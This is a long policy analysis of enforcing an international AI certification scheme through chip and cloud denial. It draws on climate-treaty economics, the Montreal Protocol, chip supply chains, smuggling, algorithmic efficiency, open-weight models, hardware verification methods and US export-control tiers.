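Suppose ten equal members are deciding whether to stop selling chips to Velland, the imaginary uncertified country. A member that stops loses 3 units in sales and makes all ten members safer by 1 unit each. If everyone stops, each member gains 10 units of safety, loses 3 in sales and ends up 7 ahead. But a member that keeps selling while the other nine stop gets 9 units of safety and loses no sales, which economists call free-riding. Each member is 2 units better off selling whatever the others do, so all ten sell and nobody is any safer.

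Climate treaties are the classic example. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, worked out how high a carbon price a country would set if it thought only of itself:

national carbon price = country's share of the world economy × worldwide damage per ton

A country with a tenth of the world economy suffers roughly a tenth of the damage from its own emissions, so it has reason to price them at only a tenth of the level that would be best for the world. Given the actual sizes of countries, the average price comes to about 12% of that level.

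Voluntary agreements do little better. In a simple version with ten identical countries, Nordhaus finds that they form five pairs, which raises the average carbon price to only a fifth of the best level. Larger groups fall apart because each member has to do more, while a country that drops out still benefits from most of what the others do. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited rich countries' emissions, had no effective penalties for staying out. When Nordhaus started a computer model with Kyoto's original members and no penalties, every simulation ended with countries doing only what they would have done alone.

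A single country sometimes gains enough from denying chips to accept the lost sales. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales to China without any certification scheme, presumably because they thought it was in their own interest. They would have much less reason to give up sales to a small, friendly country with a weak regulator.

### How many members have to enforce?

Trager and colleagues argue that the mandatory enforcement rule turns the free-rider problem "on its head to some extent", because members would have to act together to *avoid* enforcing. A small model shows why they were right to add "to some extent". The figures are invented, and the model has four quantities:

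- *c* is what enforcing costs a member.
- *b* is the benefit that the member itself gets from enforcing.
- *L* is what a member that refuses would lose if the whole certified market cut it off.
- *s* is the share of the original certified market that still enforces.

A member that enforces ends up with *b* − *c*. One that refuses loses *L* × *s*. The member therefore enforces if

*s* ≥ (*c* − *b*) / *L*

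This example uses the same values as the ten-member one, *c* = 3 and *b* = 1. A dependent member buys nearly all its chips and cloud computing from other members, so it would lose 10 if cut off. A self-sufficient member has its own chip industry and a large home market, so it would lose only 2.5.

| | Loss if everyone cuts it off (*L*) | Share of the market that must enforce | If half the market leaves |
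|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent member | 10 | 0.2 | Keeps enforcing |
| Self-sufficient member | 2.5 | 0.8 | Stops |

While everyone enforces, *s* is 1 and both the self-sufficient and the dependent members comply. If a market worth half the total leaves, *s* drops to 0.5 and the self-sufficient members stop enforcing. If those members make up 20% of the original market, *s* falls to 0.3 and the dependent members continue to enforce. If they make up 35%, *s* falls to 0.15 and the dependent members stop too. This happens without any of these governments changing its mind about AI safety, because each departure reduces what the next government would lose by leaving.

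If a large market left, enforcement would also become more expensive, because the remaining members would have to cut their AI trade with it. If that raised *c* from 3 to 7, the dependent members' threshold would rise from 0.2 to 0.6. Only half the market would remain, which is below the new threshold, so they would stop enforcing at once. Trager and colleagues warn of this cascade and think the exit of a few key markets might be enough to start it.

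The same incentives make the scheme hard to launch. When no country enforces the penalties, a country that refuses to enforce them loses nothing, so none has a reason to go first. The economist Scott Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of trade sanctions might sustain full cooperation if the treaty also had a minimum participation clause, under which obligations begin only once enough countries have joined. The IAIO's founders could agree, for example, that their trade restrictions would start when countries with 80% of the market for AI chips and cloud computing had passed them into law. Trager and colleagues suggest a delay before the rule applies, but a fixed date would not guarantee that enough countries had joined by then.

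The model also assumes that the IAIO would be willing to decertify a member that refused to enforce. Barrett's later paper, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), explains that a treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and still demand a real change in behaviour. Meeting one of these requirements often makes another harder to meet. If a treaty has strong penalties, for instance, its members may water down the obligations so that nobody is ever penalised. The IAIO's members could pass strict trade laws and then set a standard that no important country would fail. Governments could therefore still free-ride when they set the standard or voted on a certificate.

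### Trade bans in the Montreal Protocol

The best evidence that trade penalties can work comes from the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) describes how members had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-members in January 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. The treaty also provided for a ban on products from non-members that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A second ban would have covered non-members' products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by meeting the treaty's limits and submitting data to prove it.

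South Korea, which joined the treaty in 1992, is an example of how the bans might have worked. It could probably have coped without imported CFCs, since its own production rose from 36% of its consumption in 1989 to 52% in 1990. But it exported electronics worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to the American and European markets.

A year later, the members decided not to ban goods that were merely made with CFCs. Their technical experts had advised that traces of the chemicals would be very expensive to detect in some goods and impossible in others, including electronics. South Korea may therefore have given in partly to a threat that the members could not have carried out. The IAIO's proposed restriction on products designed with uncertified AI would be at least as hard to check.

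South Korea had other reasons to join. The treaty offered developing countries money, technical help and ten extra years to comply, and multinational companies had made clear they were abandoning CFCs. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before 1990, when the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. India and China had said they would not join without enough financial help. The fund's first budget, for 1991 to 1993, was $160 million, with another $80 million to be added when India and China joined.

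Membership then grew quickly, reaching 163 countries by 1997. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the trade bans from that of the money. It also describes an "accelerator" effect, in which each new member shrank the market outside the treaty and made staying out more costly. In terms of the threshold model, the fund helped to get membership past the point where the trade bans could bring in the remaining countries. The negotiators later disagreed about whether the bans were mainly meant to get countries to join or to stop CFC factories from moving to non-members.

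Barrett gives the bans more of the credit. He writes that the threat was enough, so the members never had to impose them. The bans on the chemicals did take effect, but they covered less and less trade as almost every country joined. He argues that the threat was credible because carrying it out would have helped the members. If they had kept buying from non-members, production would have moved to those countries and undone much of the members' work.

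Member countries would have a similar reason to ban AI products from uncertified countries, because the ban would stop a company from avoiding its licence by moving abroad and selling back to its old customers. Chip denial would be harder to sustain. It might slow dangerous projects abroad, but the exporting country would lose sales, and its chip companies would lobby against the denial.

Montreal's members were also reluctant to punish one another. At their 1997 meeting, with smuggling on the rise, they agreed that every member must license its imports and exports of the chemicals. But even though the treaty was working well, they rejected a proposal to ban trade in the chemicals with members that failed to set up a licensing system. That penalty would have been close to the mandatory enforcement rule. Trager and colleagues cite a more encouraging precedent in shipping, where they say requiring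 countries to write enforcement into their own laws has worked well for some rules. However, inspecting a ship already in port costs a country far less than giving up a large order for chips.

### What made CFCs easier than AI

The ozone treaty had unusual advantages. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, points out that some of the main CFC producers also developed the replacements. American companies already faced rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face them too. They could also expect the treaty to create demand for their new products. The replacements were often cheaper. According to the OECD, Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year in cleaning costs after redesigning how it made electronics.

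A country that gave up CFCs could still have refrigerators, but a government that wants its own frontier AI developer has no equally good replacement. It would lose access to chips if it stayed outside the IAIO's rules, and it would depend on other countries' models if it gave up its frontier projects. Buying models from a certified country might be good enough for a country that never planned to train frontier models itself. Chip companies also have no harmless substitute to sell in place of the denied chips, so they have less reason to support the scheme than CFC producers had to support the CFC phase-out.

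Compliance with the ozone treaty was also fairly easy to measure. A country's consumption was its production plus imports minus exports, and the treaty limited it in tonnes, weighted by how much damage each chemical did to the ozone layer. An IAIO auditor could count chips similarly, but would find it much harder to judge whether a regulator would stop a dangerous project run by the country's most important company. Members that disagreed about this would also disagree about whether to impose the penalty.

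Even with these advantages, the treaty gave rise to what DeSombre calls a "thriving black market" in the banned chemicals.

### Penalties that hurt the countries imposing them

Barrett illustrates a credible threat with a dispute over steel. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled them illegal. The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, which had been closely contested in the 2000 presidential election. The European tariffs were due to start in December 2003, less than a year before the next election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the deadline.

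The Kyoto Protocol's penalties were much weaker. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to make an extra cut of 130 tonnes in the next period. But its limit for that period required its consent, so it could demand a generous one and cancel out the penalty. Other countries could suspend it from trading emission permits, but suspending a large seller would raise the price of permits, which would give buyers a reason to oppose the suspension.

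The IAIO's members could face the same conflict. If a country that rented out a lot of cheap computing power failed its audit, companies in other member countries that used it would pay more for the alternatives, and their governments might look for reasons to certify the country anyway. If the country made essential parts for chips, cutting it off could also disrupt production in the countries imposing the penalty.

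Barrett adds that more severe threats are usually less credible, which is a problem for AI proposals that would cut a country off from advanced chips altogether. Eichner and Pethig (2015) used a numerical model to study a trade embargo on countries that refuse to join an environmental agreement. Depending on how much the countries differed, the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive. In some cases it would have held the agreement together, but the members would not have been willing to carry it out. Payments between members sometimes solved this. Members of an AI agreement could likewise compensate the countries whose chip companies lost the most sales, though the members most worried about AI would have to pay.

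### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus avoids much of this problem by choosing a penalty that benefits the countries imposing it. Members of his climate club would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a small tariff on *all* imports from non-members. When a large market imposes a small tariff, foreign sellers absorb part of it by lowering their prices, and the importing country keeps the revenue. In the threshold model, *c* could then be negative, in which case members would want to enforce even if nobody threatened them.

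In one of his examples, the United States decides whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries, with a carbon price of $25 a ton. The table shows the annual gain or loss to the United States in billions of dollars.

| | Stays out | Joins | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | 7.0 | −1.2 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff on non-members | −8.6 | 35.5 | 44.1 |

In Nordhaus's example, without a tariff, the United States does better by staying out and letting others cut emissions. With one, it has a strong reason to join, mostly because it would gain $36.7 billion by taxing imports from the countries still outside. If members gained nothing from the penalty, the advantage of joining would shrink to $7.4 billion, and if carrying out the penalty cost the United States more than that, it would be better off outside. Refusing to sell chips brings in no revenue, so an AI scheme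 would lack the strongest incentive in the example.

Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a 3% tariff was enough for the club to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, it needed a 5% tariff to achieve nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff, the highest he tried.

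Raising the carbon price makes membership more expensive but doesn't increase the tariff's harm to outsiders. At medium tariffs, so many regions refused the $100 target that the average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target. A strict AI agreement could backfire in the same way. Most countries would give up fairly little by passing a licensing law, while the leading AI countries would give up a great deal under the ban on large training runs in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A penalty strong enough to get countries to accept licensing might be far too weak to get them to accept the ban.

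The IAIO's import restrictions also cover much less trade than Nordhaus's tariffs, which would apply to all goods. He considered taxing imports only for the carbon emitted in making them, but found that this would do little to make countries join. Coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a tax on those exports would have little effect. Most countries export little AI, so a ban on their AI products would not hurt them much either. The IAIO would have to rely mainly on chip denial, or follow Nordhaus and penalise unrelated goods. He warns that tariffs on all goods could endanger the open trading system, and says governments should not use them for every worthy cause.

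His results also depend on non-members not retaliating. He would change trade law to forbid retaliation, but a powerful non-member such as China might ignore the change. *Trade sanctions and the stability of climate coalitions* finds that sanctions can help a coalition grow when it is already large, whereas retaliation can destabilise a small one. An AI agreement would be most vulnerable in its first years, when it had the fewest members to share the cost of a trade dispute.

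An agreement might be easier to start if it asked less of hesitant countries. In a model by Iverson (2024), countries in a second tier avoid tariffs by setting a carbon price at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average. The first tier then has a reason to do more, because the second tier must partly match any increase. The stable first tier includes only the United States and the EU, and the arrangement achieves about a third of the ideal cut in emissions. A similar AI agreement could require full licensing in countries with frontier developers and only data-centre reporting elsewhere. But a fraction of a safety standard would be harder to define than a fraction of a carbon price.

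Barrett has since argued for narrower agreements. In *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, he and his co-authors recommend separate climate agreements for individual industries, with trade access tied to each country's obligations. An AI agreement that covered only advanced chips and large data centres would follow this advice. It would drop the IAIO's restrictions on AI products, which are the hardest to enforce and probably matter least to most countries.

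### Do treaties with penalties work better?

Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 review of research on treaties as evidence that enforcement through trade works. The reviewers searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, according to Democracy Without Borders. Mathieu Poirier, one of the reviewers, answered "Not really" when Nautilus asked him the title question of its article *Do International Treaties Work?*

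Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that treaties on trade and finance consistently did what governments intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security generally had no measurable effect. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design choice that seemed likely to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no clear difference. If that holds for AI, the IAIO's audits would achieve little unless members acted on the results.

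The review is weaker support for the IAIO than Trager and colleagues suggest. They take it to show that agreements with enforcement provisions linked to trade and finance laws are the most likely to succeed, but its finding about trade and finance concerns treaties on those subjects. Members of a trade agreement already want access to one another's markets, and each can withdraw that access from a country that cheats. The review's finding about enforcement covers treaties on other subjects but does not single out trade penalties. Neither finding shows what happens when countries attach trade penalties to a safety agreement, so the Montreal Protocol is a closer test, though it is only one case.

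Enforcement may also look more effective than it is. Governments are more willing to accept penalties in treaties they already intend to obey, so those treaties might have done better even without the penalties. The researchers could only compare treaties as governments had written them, since they could not assign penalties at random.

Poirier and Hoffman also report signs that treaties had smaller effects when more countries took part in the negotiations, perhaps because large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. This supports starting the IAIO with a few major countries, which could agree on stricter rules. But unless these countries controlled most of the market for chips and cloud computing, a country that ignored the rules would have little to lose.

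## How much pressure can denying chips and cloud access exert?

A few countries control most of the supply of advanced chips, so together they could make AI development much harder for a country outside their agreement. Denial should work best against a country like Velland, which has no chip industry. Restrictions on chip sales have left China far behind in computing power, but its best public models are only a few months behind the leading American ones. Smugglers get chips across borders, developers rent them abroad, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given model needs.

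### Where the leverage comes from

These companies dominate the main steps in making an AI chip.

| Step | Main suppliers | China's alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines for the densest chips | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | Probably none until after 2030 |
| Making the processor | TSMC (Taiwan), ahead of Samsung and Intel | SMIC, which cannot make chips as dense |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Domestic makers, with too little supply |
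| Designing the chip | Nvidia and other American companies | Huawei and Cambricon |

A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Finer patterns fit more transistors on a chip, which lets it do more calculations. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and supplies it with data quickly. Without this memory, even a good processor spends much of its time idle.

Denying a country new chips puts more pressure on it as its existing chips fall behind. Nvidia's B300 does about 3.5 times as many operations a second as its H100, which came out in 2022. If Velland's 5,000 chips are H100s, about 1,400 B300s could replace them. According to the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia claims that its new Rubin design does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation. If so, a data centre with a fixed electricity supply would do less than a fifth as much work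 with the previous generation as with Rubin chips.

### What China can make

China is the only country under chip restrictions that has a large AI chip industry of its own. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's six million or so. Huawei's main chip for the year, the Ascend 950, is about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 and half as fast as its H100. Together, these gaps mean Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

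Epoch AI considers the supply of high-bandwidth memory the main limit on Huawei's production in the near term. The lack of advanced lithography machines will matter for longer, because SMIC can't shrink transistors as quickly as TSMC.

Huawei is trying to compensate by making bigger chips and connecting more of them. Its planned systems join 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's fastest connections link 72 chips in one rack. Connections between distant chips in Huawei's system are slower, so it can't use all 8,192 as efficiently as Nvidia uses its 72. Huawei also plans to stack processors vertically, but Somala and Bye don't expect this in its AI chips until 2030, about two years after Nvidia.

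An earlier comparison, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, estimated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and projected that they would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Huawei later announced, in September 2026, that the training version of its next chip would arrive three quarters ahead of schedule, but admitted that it could not make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

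Market share can be a misleading measure of China's AI chip supply, because domestic suppliers' share rises when foreign chips disappear, even if customers can't get as much computing power as they want. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) describes Chinese chipmakers taking market share from Nvidia, and analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect them to take nearly all of the market.

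### Smuggling and stockpiles

Smuggling matters more because Chinese chip production is so small. If Huawei produces 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, 4% of Nvidia's annual output would match Huawei's. Enforcement that kept 96% of Nvidia's chips out of China could still let the country obtain twice as much computing power as Huawei alone supplies.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers get past export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Prosecutions reveal only part of the trade, but one case can be large. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas businessman and his company had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At about $31,000 each,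 that would be some 5,000 chips, enough to fill Velland's data centre.

Nvidia long denied that its most advanced chips were reaching China this way. On 3 December 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement. Huang said Nvidia follows American export rules but can't control how its chips move through the supply chain.

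Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer under investigation for diverting chips to China. Huang said he learned of the investigation in 2024, but Nvidia kept Megaspeed as a customer until June 2025. Nvidia ended the sales after discovering that Megaspeed was reluctant to have some of its data-centre chips examined. Nvidia had no right to inspect chips it had already sold. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

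A country can also stock up before restrictions take effect. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that Huawei had used front companies to obtain more than two million processor dies from TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and manufacturers package it with memory to make a finished chip. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified memory as the bottleneck in turning Huawei's stock of dies into finished chips. Restricting one scarce part can therefore make a stockpile of another less useful.

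### Renting chips abroad

A developer that rents chips abroad doesn't need to smuggle them. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Mollman reports that other lawmakers also worry about remote access (2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

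A rough calculation shows how many chips a large training run needs:

chips needed = total operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds available)

Suppose a developer wants to complete 10^26 operations in 90 days on chips that can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100. If it achieves 40% of the chips' full speed, it needs about 32,000 of them. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140 million. A large technology company could afford the run and could hide it by splitting the rental between subsidiaries. Checking that the chips are where their seller said they were wouldn't reveal the run, because renting chips doesn't move them.

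IAIO members could end a decertified country's cloud rentals within days, so a government that relied on rented computing would have good reason to fear losing its certificate.

### More efficient algorithms

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is no more computing power than the run in that example needed. Some of them were more capable than any earlier public model. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the growth in AI capabilities in recent years to better algorithms and says outsiders have typically overestimated how much computing power Anthropic used.

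One source of progress is reinforcement learning, in which developers let a model attempt tasks and reward it for good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text nearly equally well after their initial training. After the later stages of training, they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic's totals include the computing power used for reinforcement learning.

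These figures weaken the case for using chip denial to prevent a *particular* training run. No plausible level of enforcement would stop China from carrying out a run of 10^26 operations. An Ascend 950 is half as fast as an H100, so the run would need about 64,000 of them for 90 days, or just over 4% of Huawei's expected production in 2026. Even if software problems halved the chips' useful output, the run would use less than a tenth of a year's production.

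Velland's 5,000 chips would need about 19 months for the 10^26 operations needed to train such a model. But if the computing power required to reach a given capability keeps falling tenfold every two years, as in the estimates Ho and colleagues cited, then two years from now Velland could match today's model with a run of about two months. It would first have to learn the new methods, many of which companies keep secret.

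The anonymous writer backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, sees the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. If dangerous models need only small clusters, inspectors would have to find many more clusters. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Kaplan's statement covers *most* of the 2026 models, so the largest ones may have used more computing power. The correction is fair, but an agreement would still have to deal with the smaller models that advanced the frontier.

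A simpler response is for regulators to lower their thresholds. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 operations instead of 10^26, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the change would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. The sample IAIO threshold of 10^24 now looks less outdated, though it would also cover many models that pose no serious danger.

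### Belfield's assumption

The case for the Secure Chips Agreement depends on growth in computing power continuing to drive a substantial part of AI progress. Belfield states this assumption in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He estimated that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations and thought a training run of 2 × 10^29 was possible by 2030, in a data centre using as much electricity as a city of a million people. Only a few companies could build such a data centre, and it would be almost impossible to hide.

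Steady growth between those two figures would have put the largest runs at about 2 × 10^27 by late 2026. Most of that year's Claude models used less than a twentieth of that. Belfield anticipated that something like this could happen, writing that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly, developers learned to spread training across many sites, more computing power stopped improving models, or it became hard to concentrate enough electricity in one place.

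The first of these has clearly happened, but companies haven't stopped buying computing power. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At the rental price assumed above, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than 2% of that quarter's total. The rest presumably went mostly to serving customers, experiments and other training runs.

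Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to find out which new algorithms work, and as AI systems do more of the research themselves, they will need chips to run on. McCandlish expects this automation to speed up progress even if training runs don't grow much. A country with few chips might therefore copy a known method using little computing power but struggle to discover the next one.

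Belfield's assumption therefore holds only in a weaker form. Total computing power still helps determine who stays at the frontier, but the size of a single training run is a poor guide to what a model can do. Denying a country chips remains a reasonable way to slow its national research effort, but is much less reliable for keeping it from reaching a fixed level of capability.

### Models anyone can download

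A country that can't train a good model can often download one. Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone with suitable chips run the models without the developer's permission. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these open-weight models trail the best closed models, whose developers sell access but keep the weights private. For each open-weight model, he found the first closed model to reach the same score on a combined index of tests and counted the days between the two releases.

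| Open-weight model | Developer's country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | United States | 175 |

The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Epoch AI, using a different index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, so the true lag is probably larger.

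The practical gap between open and closed models also used to be wider. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* reports that in 2023 the open model Llama 2 scored just over half as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo on a set of tests. By August 2026, leading open-weight models could do many of the same programming and agent tasks as closed ones.

Running one copy of these models doesn't take many chips. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fit in the combined memory of sixteen H100s, with a little room left for the calculations. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow up to sixteen H100s' worth of computing power outside monitored facilities. Serving millions of people would take far more chips, but a ministry or a criminal group could do a lot with a single copy.

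Forbidding companies in member countries to publish weights would do little good if China stayed outside the AI agreement, since Chinese companies released most of the leading models in the table. Chip denial therefore gives a country little reason to seek a certificate if it only wants a good model for modest use.

### What could inspectors detect?

Better tracking would close some of these gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 technical methods and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table covers the methods most relevant to chip and cloud denial.

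| Method | What it could reveal | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from their recorded owner | False records and front companies | Could start with sales records |
| Visits and cameras | Chips leaving a known data centre | The owner must allow access | Available now |
| Cloud billing records | Customers using many chips | Customers can split work between providers | Available now |
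| Identity checks on cloud customers | Customers from uncertified countries | Front companies | Needs some engineering and coordination |
| Location checks | Chips that have moved abroad | Someone could copy a chip's secret key | Needs more secure chips |
| Meters built into chips | Large unreported training runs | Older and foreign chips would lack them | Roughly 5.5 to 8 years |

Visits could start soonest because they need no new technology, though they do need the data centre owner's consent. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that they stay there. Exporters could make consent to this a condition of sale, which would have given Nvidia a clear answer when Megaspeed was reluctant to consent.

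Location checks would work remotely. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a server in Singapore could receive a reply from a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, in a little over 3 milliseconds. If smugglers moved the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from the server, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds.

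A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has moved, because network congestion also causes delays. A fast reply proves that the chip's key is nearby, but the chip itself may be elsewhere if someone has extracted the key. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips would probably need better protection against key extraction.

Location checks also can't detect remote renting, because a chip in Malaysia passes no matter who is using it. To catch a customer from an uncertified country, the cloud company has to know who the customer is and what they are running on the chips. Ansari notes that companies already collect much of this information for billing. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work.

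Even 95% accuracy could produce many false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 computing jobs were AI training and the software was right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch nine or ten of them and wrongly flag about 50 others. Regulators could reduce the problem by checking only the largest jobs, but this would encourage developers to split them up. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each, the size of Velland's data centre, might carry out a large secret run together.

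Meters inside the chips would give better evidence. One design adds 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, each of which checks that the owner still has permission to use the chip. Together they would occupy less than 1% of an H100. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such a system would take 18 months to four years, and that getting it into enough chips would take another four years. He worries that chipmaking may have spread to more countries by then, which would make it harder to require the meters everywhere. Chips that Huawei makes for the Chinese market would have them only if China agreed.

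### Delay, cost and political pressure

Chip denial could slow a country's frontier developers, make AI more expensive for everyone in the country, or persuade its government to change its policy. The evidence is strongest for higher costs. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that controls on chipmaking equipment make large-scale chip production more expensive for China. Chinese chips also have less reliable software than Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep choosing Western chips when they can get them and to be at a disadvantage when they can't.

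Denying a country chips hurts it more as more of its people use AI, because training happens only occasionally but every question a user asks takes computing power. A country with scarce chips has to divide them between its researchers and everyone else. Velland, for example, could not train a large model without taking chips from its medical-imaging company. This puts real pressure on an economy, though it falls largely on hospitals and businesses that have no say in AI policy.

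There is also reasonable evidence that denying chips has delayed Chinese AI developers, but nobody knows by how much. Huawei is about four years behind in chips, while the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind in performance. Smuggled and rented chips, efficient algorithms and learning from other companies' models could all help explain the difference. With unlimited chips, Chinese developers might have drawn level or gone ahead, so the three-month gap doesn't measure how much denial delayed them. Most other countries have no frontier developer, so denial would delay little there.

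There is no evidence that denying chips makes governments regulate AI more safely. China has responded to American restrictions by building up its own chip industry, which will make future restrictions less effective. But China could not have regained access by passing an AI safety law, so its response isn't a fair test of certification. Thailand and many countries on the FATF's grey list did reform when foreign governments or banks restricted them, but they knew what they had to do to end the restrictions.

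A certificate would probably have the most influence on a government that wants large data centres but can't make its own chips. Such a government would struggle to build those centres with smuggled chips, and downloadable models would only increase its need for computing power. China has the most ways to manage without a certificate.

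## What happened when the United States sorted countries for chip access?

The United States has sorted countries for access to AI chips twice, in January 2025 and November 2026. Both times, a country's supply depended on how American officials judged it, so these attempts are the closest thing to a trial of the certification proposals. The judgement depended mainly on whether the country was an ally and whether its companies might pass chips or computing power on to China, and had little to do with how well the country regulated AI. The United States abandoned the first attempt two days before exporters had to comply, and the second is only a few weeks old.

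### Three groups of countries

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) describes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips. Exceptions to that requirement divided countries into three groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts 18 allies in the most favoured group and about 120 countries in the middle one.

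| Group | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | No cap |
| Middle group | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates | Licences up to a national cap |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea | Almost none |

The cap used a measure called total processing performance:

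total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. Each country in the middle group could import chips with a combined score of up to 790 million by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could also order up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these small orders did not count towards the cap. Velland's order for 3,000 chips would have counted, whether or not Velland had an AI law.

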